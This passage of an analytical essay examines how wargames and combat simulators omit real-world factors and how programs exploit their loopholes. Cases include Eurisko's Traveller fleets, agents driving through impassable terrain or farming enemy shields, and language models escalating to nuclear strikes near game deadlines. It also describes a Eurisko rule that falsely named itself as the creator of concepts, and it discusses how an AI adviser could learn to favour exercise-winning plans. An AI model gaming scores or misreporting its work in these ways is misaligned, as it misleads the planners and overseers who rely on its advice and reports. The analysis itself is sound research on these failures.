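With so few games, chance could account for some of the difference. If deadlines had no effect, there would still be about a 3 per cent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in the deadline games. GPT-5.2 also had easier opponents in those games, facing Claude, the strongest player overall, in only three of the eight, compared with three of the four open-ended games. But against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 still lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines.

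A more serious problem, which Payne acknowledges, is that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in content from those without. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the player faced the threat of a nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government, and in one of these the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive. Text like that could lead to nuclear strikes even without a deadline. Payne argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the scenarios' content to explain the shift. He also says that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce a deadline. That would be the fairest comparison, but he doesn't say how many such rounds there were, and his list of open-ended games includes none from that scenario.

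Half of the deadline games ended in a knockout more than two turns early, so a last-turn gamble cannot explain those. The open-ended games also had a last turn, since the models knew about the 40-turn maximum. In one of them, Claude described its position as catastrophic and jumped to threatening a strategic nuclear strike on turn 40, although it had publicly signalled something much milder, and it won the game. This may be a horizon effect, even though Payne counts the game as having no deadline. However, Claude made the same threat in most of its games.

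Another rule contributed to the most extreme results. To represent accidents, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more aggressive. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents never made an action milder, and that they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Both were deadline games in which GPT-5.2 had chosen less aggressive actions. Those choices, a final nuclear warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes, were still far above its usual level in the open-ended games.

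A player has reason to exploit the last turn only if there is something to win by it, so the goal that a game sets may matter as much as the time limit. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI models played a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out short of war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but the game turned nuclear when Red had the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and did not test deadlines.

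### Exploit or sound response

Some deadlines are real. If a ceasefire takes effect at noon and each side will keep the ground it holds, a commander has good reason to attack in the morning. In the mineral contest in Payne's study, the mining permits expire after 15 turns and the side with more territory gets them all, so GPT-5.2's haste on turn 15 was a reasonable response to the scenario.

The scenario gave no reason why the nuclear strike would have few consequences. A country that used a nuclear weapon to win a mining concession would face retaliation, and probably the hostility of most other governments, but the game ended when the permits were awarded, before any of this could happen. The strike was partly a sound response to a deadline, but it also exploited the game's ending, and that made a nuclear weapon look like a sensible way to obtain minerals.

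Even the haste is questionable in the standoff scenario, which has a 12-turn limit although nothing in its story would end the crisis then. In the first-strike scenario, players read that the conflict "is not about territorial gain", yet territory decides the winner at the deadline. In the regime-survival scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote one turn before the deadline that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". It had evidently noticed how the game was scored, although a model's stated reasons are not always the real cause of its choice.

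Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the mineral contest in four versions. The permits would either expire on turn 15 or stay open, and the game would either stop on turn 15 or continue to turn 30, with retaliation and its consequences included in the score. A model that responds to the permits would hurry whenever they expire, even if the game continues, while a model that exploits the game's ending would turn to nuclear weapons when the game is about to stop, even if the permits stay open. League and Dawson propose a similar experiment on goals and on how models choose their moves, using one fixed model and one scenario. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs.

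## Plans that depend on what the model leaves out

A game can leave out a plan's drawbacks even when they would appear well before the last turn. If the rules do not track fuel, an armoured column can drive any distance without running out. Fuel is then an omitted factor, something that would affect the real conflict but does not affect the exercise score.

Suppose plan A scores 12 and plan B scores 10, and a fuel shortage that the game ignores would cost A 6 points and B only 1. A is really worth 6 and B is worth 9, so the game has put the worse plan first. If the shortage cost each plan 6, A would still be ahead, by 6 to 4. An omission reverses the ranking when

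(cost omitted from A) − (cost omitted from B) > (A's score) − (B's score).

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 2.

The higher-scoring plan will often be the one that would suffer more from what the game leaves out, because precautions use up forces. Plan B may have scored only 10 because it left two battalions behind to guard the supply road. In a game without supply, those battalions are useless there. A player who notices this can send them forward to join the attack, and whatever he gains by leaving the road unguarded is an exploit.

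Modellers leave out some factors because they are hard to measure. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that combat modellers tend to treat factors such as skill, morale and leadership as constant, or omit them, because they believe nobody can measure their effects. Games also leave out things that are easy to count, such as trucks.

### Trucks in the Baltic games

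Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, RAND ran a series of wargames about a Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It called the findings "unambiguous". David Shlapak and Michael Johnson, who worked on the games, projected that the Russian army would overrun all three countries in three days.

In November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Army officer Alex Vershinin replied in *Feeding the Bear*, published in War on the Rocks, that Russia had the combat power for such an advance but not enough trucks. He assumed that a truck averages 45 miles an hour, takes an hour to load and another to unload, and runs for up to 12 hours a day.

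| Distance from supply dump | Hours per round trip | Trips per day | Supplies delivered, compared with 45 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| 90 miles | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 180 miles | 10 | 1 | 33% |

Vershinin estimated that the Russian army could not meet its needs more than 90 miles beyond its supply dumps. Replacing one volley from all the rocket launchers in one of its field armies would take 56 to 90 truckloads, about half the capacity of that army's dry-cargo trucks. The Baltic railways use the Russian gauge, but Russian invaders would need days to put a captured railhead into service. They would have to finish the invasion within 96 hours, before NATO's first reinforcements arrived.

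He therefore wanted NATO to draw the Russians deep into its territory and attack their trucks and rail bridges. A decisive battle at the frontier would suit Russia, because its supply lines would still be short. In a game that doesn't model trucks, NATO would gain nothing by giving up the ground, so a stand at the frontier would probably score higher.

In mid-2022, RAND researchers who had worked on such games compared them with the war in Ukraine. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* that the Russian army had supply problems from very early on, so they question whether it could have sustained a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. The comparison is imperfect because Moscow expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and did not prepare for a hard fight, whereas the games assumed that it would prepare more seriously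 for a war with NATO.

The games also made assumptions that favored NATO. *Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned*, in War on the Rocks, acknowledges that the gamers assumed NATO could receive its brigades, move them to the front, and command and support them there, which "may have ignored significant shortfalls". Omissions on both sides may partly cancel out when a staff is estimating who would win, but they are less likely to when it is comparing two NATO plans, one of which needs far more support than the other.

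### Soldiers, commanders and allies who always do their part

*Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) found that most US military wargames and simulations leave out the will to fight or include only minor stand-ins for it. The soldiers in these simulations feel no fear and need no sleep. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) calls them "super soldiers" and describes what happened when a RAND team made them more human.

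The team took an Army infantry simulation and added parts of a psychological model developed for the video game *Close Combat*. Each soldier started with traits such as aggressiveness, became afraid when the enemy shot at him or hit his friends, and might then run away or hesitate to fire. In 7,840 runs across several scenarios, these additions always changed the results, often by 20 or 30 per cent and in a few cases by about 60 per cent. In one series, at least one soldier in ten fled in every scenario.

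Almost any addition to a simulation will change its results, so this does not prove that the new results were closer to real combat. But changes of that size could easily reverse a close comparison between plans, such as a frontal assault and a slower plan that exposes fewer men. Hodges and colleagues accept that some simulations have narrow technical purposes and do not need to model human behaviour.

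Games can also leave out command friction, the delays and misunderstandings that build up between an order and its execution. American and Ukrainian officers held eight major tabletop wargames to prepare Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which was supposed to reach the Sea of Azov. After 100 days it had retaken 20 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine’s counteroffensive failed* (2023). The plan called for an advance of nearly nine miles (14 kilometres) on the first day alone. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports that the troops had expected minefields but not such dense ones. The failure shows how far a war can depart from a rehearsed plan, but not how much command friction contributed. American and Ukrainian officials disagree sharply about the causes, and underestimating the minefields was an error about the enemy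 rather than command friction.

A game may also leave out the chance that an ally refuses to cooperate. In its Taiwan study, CSIS calls Japan the linchpin, because American fighters cannot take part effectively without bases there. The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* stresses that the United States needs the Japanese government's permission to operate from them. Suppose plan A bases every fighter in Japan and is worth 12 if Tokyo agrees but 2 if it refuses. Plan B keeps half of them elsewhere and is worth 10 if Tokyo agrees and 8 if it refuses. Plan A is better only if the chance of permission is above 75 per cent, but it always scores higher in a game that guarantees permission.

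Domestic politics could affect even the number of trucks available. Vershinin noted that Russia could call up reservists and civilian vehicles but expected the public to resist. During the First Chechen War, a large antiwar movement led by soldiers' mothers appeared within two months. He overestimated the resistance, since Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022 and kept fighting. A designer who adds politics to a game can therefore still misjudge its effects.

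### Escalation in the Taiwan games

CSIS left nuclear weapons out of its 24 runs of the Taiwan game. Becca Wasser, who took part and runs the gaming laboratory at another Washington think tank, said this was a sensible way to keep the game manageable (Insinna and Katz, 2022, *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*). But it meant neither side had to consider whether its conventional attacks might lead to a nuclear war.

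A team from CSIS and MIT later added nuclear weapons to the game and ran it 15 times. Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, report that the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. Three of the games ended in a nuclear holocaust. The nuclear danger was therefore greatest when the United States was doing best by the standards of the conventional game, which left that danger out. They conclude that total victory was unachievable and that Washington should offer China a way to end the war without humiliation. The conventional game could not show how such an offer might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

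Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes a different game in which neither side thought the other would use nuclear weapons. But after American attacks on the mainland, a Chinese team used a low-yield one against Guam.

None of these games can be used to estimate the probability of nuclear use, because players, not Chinese leaders, made the decisions. But even a small probability can change how the plans rank. If a nuclear war would subtract 1,000 points, plan A loses its two-point lead when its probability of leading to such a war is more than 0.2 percentage points higher than plan B's.

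### The first strike in Global 2000

The US Navy's Global game of August 2000, with about 600 players and guests, explored network-centric operations, in which every part of a force shares what any part knows. The designers removed nearly all political limits on purpose. Watman (2001), in *Global 2000*, calls this a necessary "laboratory condition" for seeing what a networked force could do. (He chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department at the time.)

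In the scenario, Red plans to use its annual exercise as cover for seizing parts of Brown, an ally of Blue. Blue has a grid of sensors to watch Red's forces and a plan to strike them, even if that means firing first. During play, the sensors showed that Red was massing for an attack and some of its units would soon disperse. The experts playing Blue's national leadership decided this was "unambiguous warning" and approved the strikes before Red had attacked Brown, although Red had already tried to attack the sensor grid. Red still occupied part of Brown, but it never recovered from the disruption.

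Watman says that a realistic national leadership would have slowed events down and approved fewer targets. Allies often make restraint a condition of joining an American operation. Suppose Red's forces stay massed for 24 hours. A networked staff can prepare a strike in four hours, while an ordinary staff needs 30. If approval is instant, only the networked staff strikes in time. If the government and its allies need two days to agree, both staffs strike too late, so the network makes no difference.

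The unrealistic leadership therefore undermines the official report's praise for speed of command, as Rubel objected. Watman warns against drawing broad conclusions from one game, but he suspects that the pressure on Blue to strike early was real, because information about an enemy quickly goes out of date. The game provides some evidence that a faster force would be tempted to strike first, but very little evidence that its government would allow it to.

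Other findings did not depend on the politics the game left out. Within an hour, the players had overloaded their computer network with large files. Anyone could edit an order and repost it, so they soon could not tell which version was valid. The officers were actually trying to run a staff over a network, so this command friction was real, and it is evidence against the idea that networking by itself makes command faster.

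### An algorithm from before night vision

An outdated number can have the same effect as a missing factor. Programmers updated the Rand Strategic Assessment System in other ways over the years but left in its old 25 per cent figure for Blue's night attacks. In the essay appended to the study by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel explains that such errors survive because programmers usually reuse old code instead of starting from scratch.

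The error could have reversed a choice between day and night attacks. Suppose Blue attacks 20 targets, and the score is targets destroyed minus aircraft lost. By day, Blue destroys 14 targets and loses five aircraft, for a score of 9. By night, with the true success rate of 60 per cent, it destroys 12 and loses one, for a score of 11. With the old figure of 25 per cent, the night attack destroys five targets and scores 4, so a staff that trusted the program would send its pilots by day.

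Red could have exploited the same number by moving his columns only after dark, which would have protected them from Blue's aircraft far more than darkness still did in reality.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Designers can also leave part of the purpose out of the victory conditions, which lets players win by starting a global war. According to Weuve and colleagues, players with fairly junior real-life jobs are especially likely to miss an unwritten condition, because they concentrate on the tactical problem and have little experience of the decisions their superiors make.

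Players can also overlook a political limit at the start of a game. Weuve and colleagues mention players who assume that the national leadership will approve an unlikely policy of pre-emption. The leadership in Global 2000 did approve such a policy, so the assumption would have been correct in that game.

Writing the condition into the rules solves only part of the problem. If Blue loses when it starts a global war, the game also needs a way to decide which actions would start one, and a program that tracks only ships and aircraft cannot do that.

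### An omission that suits one game and not another

Rubel defends leaving out whatever does not serve a game's purpose. He also supports simplifying politics because free play by national leaders tends to disrupt the military part of a game. If Blue's leaders had spent August 2000 negotiating, the players would have learned little about networks. Weuve and colleagues also accept that a scenario may test military options in a crisis that governments would normally handle by diplomacy first.

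This is a good defence of the original game, but not of later uses of its score. The conventional Taiwan game can reasonably compare two ways of attacking an invasion fleet at sea, because they probably carry a similar risk of nuclear war, but it cannot fairly compare either one with strikes on ports in mainland China. If a developer used the game to score an AI adviser and the adviser proposed such strikes, the developer would be making that comparison, and the score would not show that the game was no longer suitable.

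Exercise data can carry the same problem into AI research. Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, describe an exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and say that its data will inform further work with large language models. The organisers designed the exercise to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan, which is a sensible way to study how each side responds to nuclear use. But because the escalation was built into the exercise, a model cannot learn from the data which conventional plans would have avoided it.

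## Programs that found loopholes in wargames and combat simulators

A computer program can play a wargame thousands of times, so it has many more chances than a human player to find a loophole. The best-known case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. He used it to design fleets for a national wargame tournament in the United States in 1981 and 1982, and won both times.

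### A fleet for a trillion credits

The tournament used the space combat rules of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and had to choose about 50 features for each ship, such as its armour, engines and weapons. Lenat says in *EURISKO* (1983) that most battles needed little tactical skill because the designs of the two fleets decided them. He had never played the game before the tournament.

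Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game, such as weapons, agility and types of damage. He also supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko then repeated a cycle:

1. It altered the fleet, for example by changing the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between the new fleet and another one.
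3. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed general rules that would explain the result, such as "more armour is better".
4. It checked those rules against earlier battles and used the ones that held up to guide the next changes.

Eurisko also scored the usefulness of each concept from 0 to 1,000. The score for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them.

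Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a figure of about 10,000 simulated battles, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing. That averages just under eight minutes per battle, which is consistent with Lenat's statement that each took between two and 30 minutes.

The winning fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five of them were of one slow, heavily armoured type that carried many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with light armour and one huge gun each, and the game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 giant ships were best. Lenat describes a typical battle:

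| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

By then Eurisko had lost 50 ships and the opponent 19, the same losses Johnson gives for the first match. A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot.

### The loopholes in the fleet

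Some of the fleet's features plainly exploited the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew killed one person and left enough to keep fighting. Most of the ships also carried a single laser solely to absorb damage, because the game distributed damage among a ship's systems in a way that Lenat calls somewhat unrealistic.

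The fleet included a tiny, unarmed and extremely agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko found this design when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a fleet and the enemy kept missing it. A small, fast craft may well be hard to hit in reality too, but the exploit was to combine it with a repair rule that let a player keep one ship in the front line while withdrawing and repairing all the others. A losing player could restart the battle this way as often as he liked, until he was winning. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

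Lenat describes another of Eurisko's tricks in a companion paper. The rules required each fleet to hold back a certain tonnage as fuel tenders, ships that carry fuel for the others. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them for damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but other players had used it only in desperation.

### A second win under new rules

For the 1982 tournament, the organisers banned repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable craft almost useless, and slowed the exchange between tenders and front-line ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week beforehand. A week would not have been enough to produce the first design, but Eurisko could reuse its more general rules, such as one saying that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Most ships in the new fleet were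 very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the previous year's fleet.

According to Lenat's companion paper, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made this trick famous in a 2009 article, part of which appears in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. In the article, Lenat says that any damaged ship would sink itself.

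The companion paper, published in 1983, confirms the trick but mentions only one such ship. Gladwell's article is less reliable on the 1981 fleet. In it, Lenat describes small ships with powerful weapons and no defence, but in 1983 he had described heavy armour and small weapons. He may have confused the two years when he told the story decades later.

After the second win, the organisers said they would discontinue the tournament if Lenat entered and won again, and he withdrew.

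### How much the program did

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent. He let the program run overnight, and each morning he removed the rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone.

Sceptics have since suggested that Lenat did most of the work and used the program mainly to run battles. Nobody could check this for decades because he kept the source code private. In 2023, after his death, a programmer found it in a public archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports that another enthusiast has since run the program with almost no changes. Eurisko was therefore a working program, but this doesn't show which of the 1981 ideas came from Lenat and which came from the program.

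Eurisko recorded whether a person or one of its own rules had created each concept, but this record could be wrong. Johnson reports that one rule raised its usefulness score by finding the most highly rated new concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

The runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, which weakens the case for the program's originality, since a human player had apparently found much of the same design. But who deserves credit makes little difference to what the example shows about wargames, because thousands of simulated battles selected the ideas that worked under the rules of *Traveller*.

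Lenat called the discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and thought few would apply to real naval design. He believed Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped. Most players designed ships by analogy with real ones, whereas the program had few assumptions about what a good fleet should look like. Koster, in *How David Beats Goliath*, quotes a later remark by Lenat that any finite set of rules is "a very incomplete approximation of reality".

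### How a learning agent searches a simulator

Many recent programs for combat simulators use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes the procedure. The simulator gives the agent the current state, such as unit positions. The agent chooses an action according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The simulator carries out the action and returns a new state and a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

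Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random and tries things that no officer would consider. Suppose a loophole opens when a unit makes an odd move in a particular place, which happens by chance once in 100,000 steps. Over 40 million steps, the agent would make that move about 400 times. If the move brings a higher reward, the algorithm makes it more common.

Eurisko recorded its discoveries as rules that Lenat could read. A modern agent stores what it has learned as numbers in a neural network, so researchers usually have to work out its tactics by watching it play.

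### Tanks across impassable ground

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports such a case from the US Army Research Laboratory. In the TigerClaw scenario, Blue's troops have to cross a wadi (a desert valley) and defeat the Red force. In early experiments, an agent found a fault in the simulator that let armoured units drive across impassable terrain.

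One version of TigerClaw, built in *StarCraft II*, had the wadi as its main obstacle, with only a few places to cross. Blue earned 10 points for crossing it. If the fault applied to the wadi, the agent could collect those points without fighting for a crossing, and the exercise would no longer test the agent's ability to deal with the terrain.

A rising reward isn't enough to identify an exploit, because a clever flanking march would raise the reward too. Goecks and colleagues say that researchers often miss exploits during training and find them only by closely examining the trained agent's behaviour.

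The trained agent in the *StarCraft II* version scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer troops. This is weak evidence of skill in war, because an agent that learns which units to attack first is partly learning the researchers' estimates of how much damage each unit can do and withstand. The researchers made those estimates to create a fight that would challenge both sides.

They also ran the scenario in OpSim, a military planning simulator. The agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. Compared with a commander program that followed rules written by military experts, it cut Blue's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It fought only with its most powerful armoured and infantry companies and kept vulnerable units out of the battle. The tactic is believable, but OpSim's combat figures may account for some of the margin.

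Goecks and colleagues also worry that agents will sacrifice units whenever this raises the final score. They subtracted points for losses but found it hard to balance this penalty against the other goals.

### Regrowing shields and a borrowed commander

Dharna and colleagues collect two first-hand accounts from researchers who trained teams of agents to fight small battles in *StarCraft II*. In one, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including the regenerating shields of a species called the Protoss. The agents learned to leave the enemy alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again. If a unit had 100 points of shield and 100 of health, killing it immediately would earn 200 points, but the agents could earn up to 100 more each time they let the shield recover.

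In the other account, the reward rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents were leaving the area where the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over the units and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary so this could no longer happen.

The second fault was in the connection between the game and the training software. A military simulator that works well for human staffs could develop a similar fault when developers connect an agent to it. OpSim, for instance, needed a new interface because its makers had not designed it for AI.

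Some developers train agents inside a neural network that imitates a game, which is often faster than running the game itself. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained in an imitation of the shooting game *Doom*, where monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that made the fireballs vanish as they formed, which no movement can do in the real game. The network had learned from examples of play and was unreliable in situations unlike them, and the agent learned to bring about such situations because they earned it more reward.

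### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. A program from Heron Systems defeated those of seven other companies and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the win to the program's aggressive and precise manoeuvres.

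According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program usually fought the other programs by turning straight towards them, firing its gun head-on and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. American pilots in training may not normally attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. This is partly to prevent accidents and partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose his own engine, which can happen in war too.

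The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) points out that the program had perfect information, which nobody has in real combat. It also quotes Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who ran the contest, as suggesting that the program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

A manoeuvre banned in training may still be good tactics. The head-on attack was an exploit to the extent that its success depended on harmless wreckage or on information a real aircraft would lack. Against the other programs, Heron's program scored 213 kills and lost 16 aircraft, or about 13 kills per loss. If wreckage had also destroyed its aircraft after one kill in five, it would have lost about 59 aircraft, with fewer than four kills per loss. That is still a winning record, but an air force might not accept the losses. This estimate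 also doesn't correct for the program's perfect information, which may have helped it aim.

According to *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, a successor to the program flew on a real test aircraft, the X-62A, in 2024. Such a flight can show how well an agent controls an aircraft with real sensors, but testing the danger from wreckage would require destroying an aircraft at close range.

### Using agents to find faults in simulators

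Goecks and colleagues suggest that if agents are good at finding a simulator's faults, developers can train them to do this and repair whatever they find. Developers would need to retrain the agents after every repair, because a repair can open new loopholes, as the *Traveller* organisers discovered in 1982.

An agent is trained only to maximize reward, so it is much better at revealing faults that help its own side. With the Rand Strategic Assessment System's outdated figure for night attacks, for example, an agent playing Blue would attack by day, which would not seem odd to an observer. An agent playing Red would move only at night, which would be easier to notice, so developers should train agents for both sides.

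One large loophole can hide smaller ones. If driving through a cliff wins every battle, the agent gains nothing by exploiting artillery that never runs out of shells, so that fault can go unnoticed. Even after many repairs, an agent may behave sensibly only because it hasn't found the remaining faults. Some exploits are also hard for people to recognise, because a missile that hits slightly too often is less obviously wrong than a tank on a cliff.

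### The hope that agents will find new tactics

Many researchers want agents in combat simulators because they expect the agents to find good plans that people would miss. Black and Darken, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, hope to develop a superhuman agent that could advise military planners. They explain this hope in another paper (Black and Darken, 2024), citing the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody can list the things that would not occur to him. Senior officers have also had much the same training and careers, so they may overlook the same options. An agent that learns from experience in a simulator wouldn't share that background.

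Black and Darken report that chess players learned new tactics from computers, and that Go players made better decisions when they could study AlphaGo's reasoning. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) claims that an agent playing Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players capture land with armies, made feints and sidesteps that even the top players had not used.

But Lenat thought the same freedom from habit had led Eurisko to its loopholes, and the Generals.io agent shows how similar skilful play and exploiting a loophole can be. It learned to capture enemy land just before the game gives each player new troops according to the land they hold. This is skilful timing in Generals.io, but it would be an exploit in a wargame with the same rule, because a real army doesn't receive reinforcements as soon as it captures land.

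An agent's tactics can also depend on how developers train it. Goecks and colleagues describe earlier research in which an agent followed different principles of war depending on how heavily it discounted later rewards. A planner who sees an agent concentrate its forces would therefore need to know whether it still does so when trained with other settings.

Black and Darken work mainly with Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulator that scores kills, losses and control of towns. One of their agents has several methods of playing. At each step it predicts the final score for each method and uses the one with the highest prediction. It scored about 63 per cent better than the best single method. They argue that they can add new methods without checking each one carefully, because the agent uses only the best. But always choosing the highest prediction favours predictions that are too high, which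 is a reason for caution. These errors evidently did not ruin the agent's results in Atlatl. Researchers can find them there by comparing predictions with the real score, but that comparison does not show how Atlatl itself differs from war.

In 2024, Black and Darken wrote that no AI agent had generally outperformed humans at wargaming. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) explains that agents that did well in small scenarios often did badly in larger ones, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Better agents would be more useful to planners, but they would also search the simulator more thoroughly for loopholes.

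Black and Darken do not want agents to replace human judgement. They cite the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who found that as chess programs improved, their human partners increasingly checked the machine's moves against a broader strategy. A chess player doing this knows the rules completely, but a military planner would also need to know where the simulator departs from war. In the *StarCraft II* and TigerClaw experiments, even the people who had built the simulations learned this only by watching what the agents did.

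## How an AI adviser could learn to play the exercise

Eurisko and the agents trained in combat simulators chose their moves directly, whereas an AI adviser built on a language model writes recommendations that people accept or reject. Even if it never reads the exercise's rules, it can come to favour plans that win exercises over plans that would work in war, because people use exercise scores to decide which advice, or which adviser, to keep.

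### Five routes from the score to the advice

The amounts of selection in this table are invented, but they give an idea of how much the routes differ.

| Route | Amount of selection | What the adviser has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes | 16 attempts at each of 1,000 scenarios, over many passes | Situation reports, with some sign of which turn it is |
| Choosing the best of many plans | One plan in 200, for every decision | Nothing about the rules, because a simulator does the choosing |
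| Revising the prompt | One version in 30 | The revised instructions |
| Choosing between vendors | One adviser in five | Nothing, though a vendor's engineers may have studied the rules |
| Imitating past winners | One player in two, plus whatever the winners had learned | Records of what the winners did |

Training on outcomes is the most direct way for an AI adviser to learn to play the exercise, because it applies reinforcement learning to the advice itself. The effect accumulates because each round of training starts from what the previous round favoured.

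This method works for language models in other games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models first on examples and then on the results of games, as decided by the rules. The second stage raised the win rate of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by 32 percentage points in the games it trained on and by 4 points in new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B gained 21 and 7 points respectively. Most of what the models learned was therefore useful only in the games they had practised, and a developer who tested only on those games would badly overestimate the general improvement. This doesn't show that the models learned exploits, since every game has its own legitimate skills.

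Selecting the best of many plans can favour loopholes without changing the adviser. Suppose a program uses the adviser to generate 200 plans, runs each in a simulator and gives the commander the one that scores highest. Even if few of the adviser's plans exploit a loophole, a batch that large will probably include one that does. If that plan scores highest, the commander will see it instead of the adviser's usual plan, which may be excellent.

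With prompt revision, a person or another language model reads the record of each exercise, adds a lesson to the adviser's instructions, and keeps the new version if the score improves. Thirty revisions are not many, but they aren't random, because the reader can notice that late attacks go unpunished and add that to the instructions. The exploit is then easy to find because it is written there in plain words.

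An agent may also learn little from prompt revision. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) studied language agents that played the same games repeatedly and drew on lessons from earlier attempts. In Circle-Cat, the player places walls to keep a cat from reaching the edge of the board. In its 51st game, one agent still reacted to the nearest threat and overlooked the gaps its earlier walls had left, although it had already reflected on that mistake.

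Choosing between five vendors selects only weakly, but the choice may rest on very few games. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame benchmark for language models, reports one agent's results in 16 scenarios against demonstration programs. On average, the agent won 19 per cent of its games against the red program and 63 per cent against the blue one. In one scenario it lost every game against red and won every game against blue. A buyer who tried one vendor's adviser on the easy side and another's on the hard side would learn almost nothing about either. A vendor who knew the exercise in advance could also test many versions of its adviser on it and bring only the best performer.

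A model trained to imitate wargame players picks up their habits. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a model trained on transcripts of 2,847 wargames, 1,247 of them from US Army exercises. If the description is accurate, the model learned mainly by predicting the next word, so it would copy losers as readily as winners. Developers who wanted better advice might keep only the winners' transcripts. If those included the session that Frank's cadets Larry and Moe won, the model would be trained to copy their last-turn point-grabbing.

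The supply of such records may grow. *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation in September 2026 for colonels and Navy captains who want to become generals or admirals. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026) says the formats will include digital wargames and AI-enabled evaluations. An officer whose promotion depends on a digital wargame has good reason to study how it is scored, and a model trained on records of that officer's play would pick up what the officer had learned.

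### Five rounds of training

The habit could develop in a game like the invented one described earlier, which ends after turn eight. An attack on the last turn gains a side 10 points in the game but leaves it 8 points worse off in the campaign.

On turn eight the adviser reads a situation report and recommends either attacking with the reserves or holding them back. At first it recommends the attack in 10 per cent of games. The final score is 10 points higher on average when it recommends the attack. With either recommendation, luck and the earlier turns make scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points.

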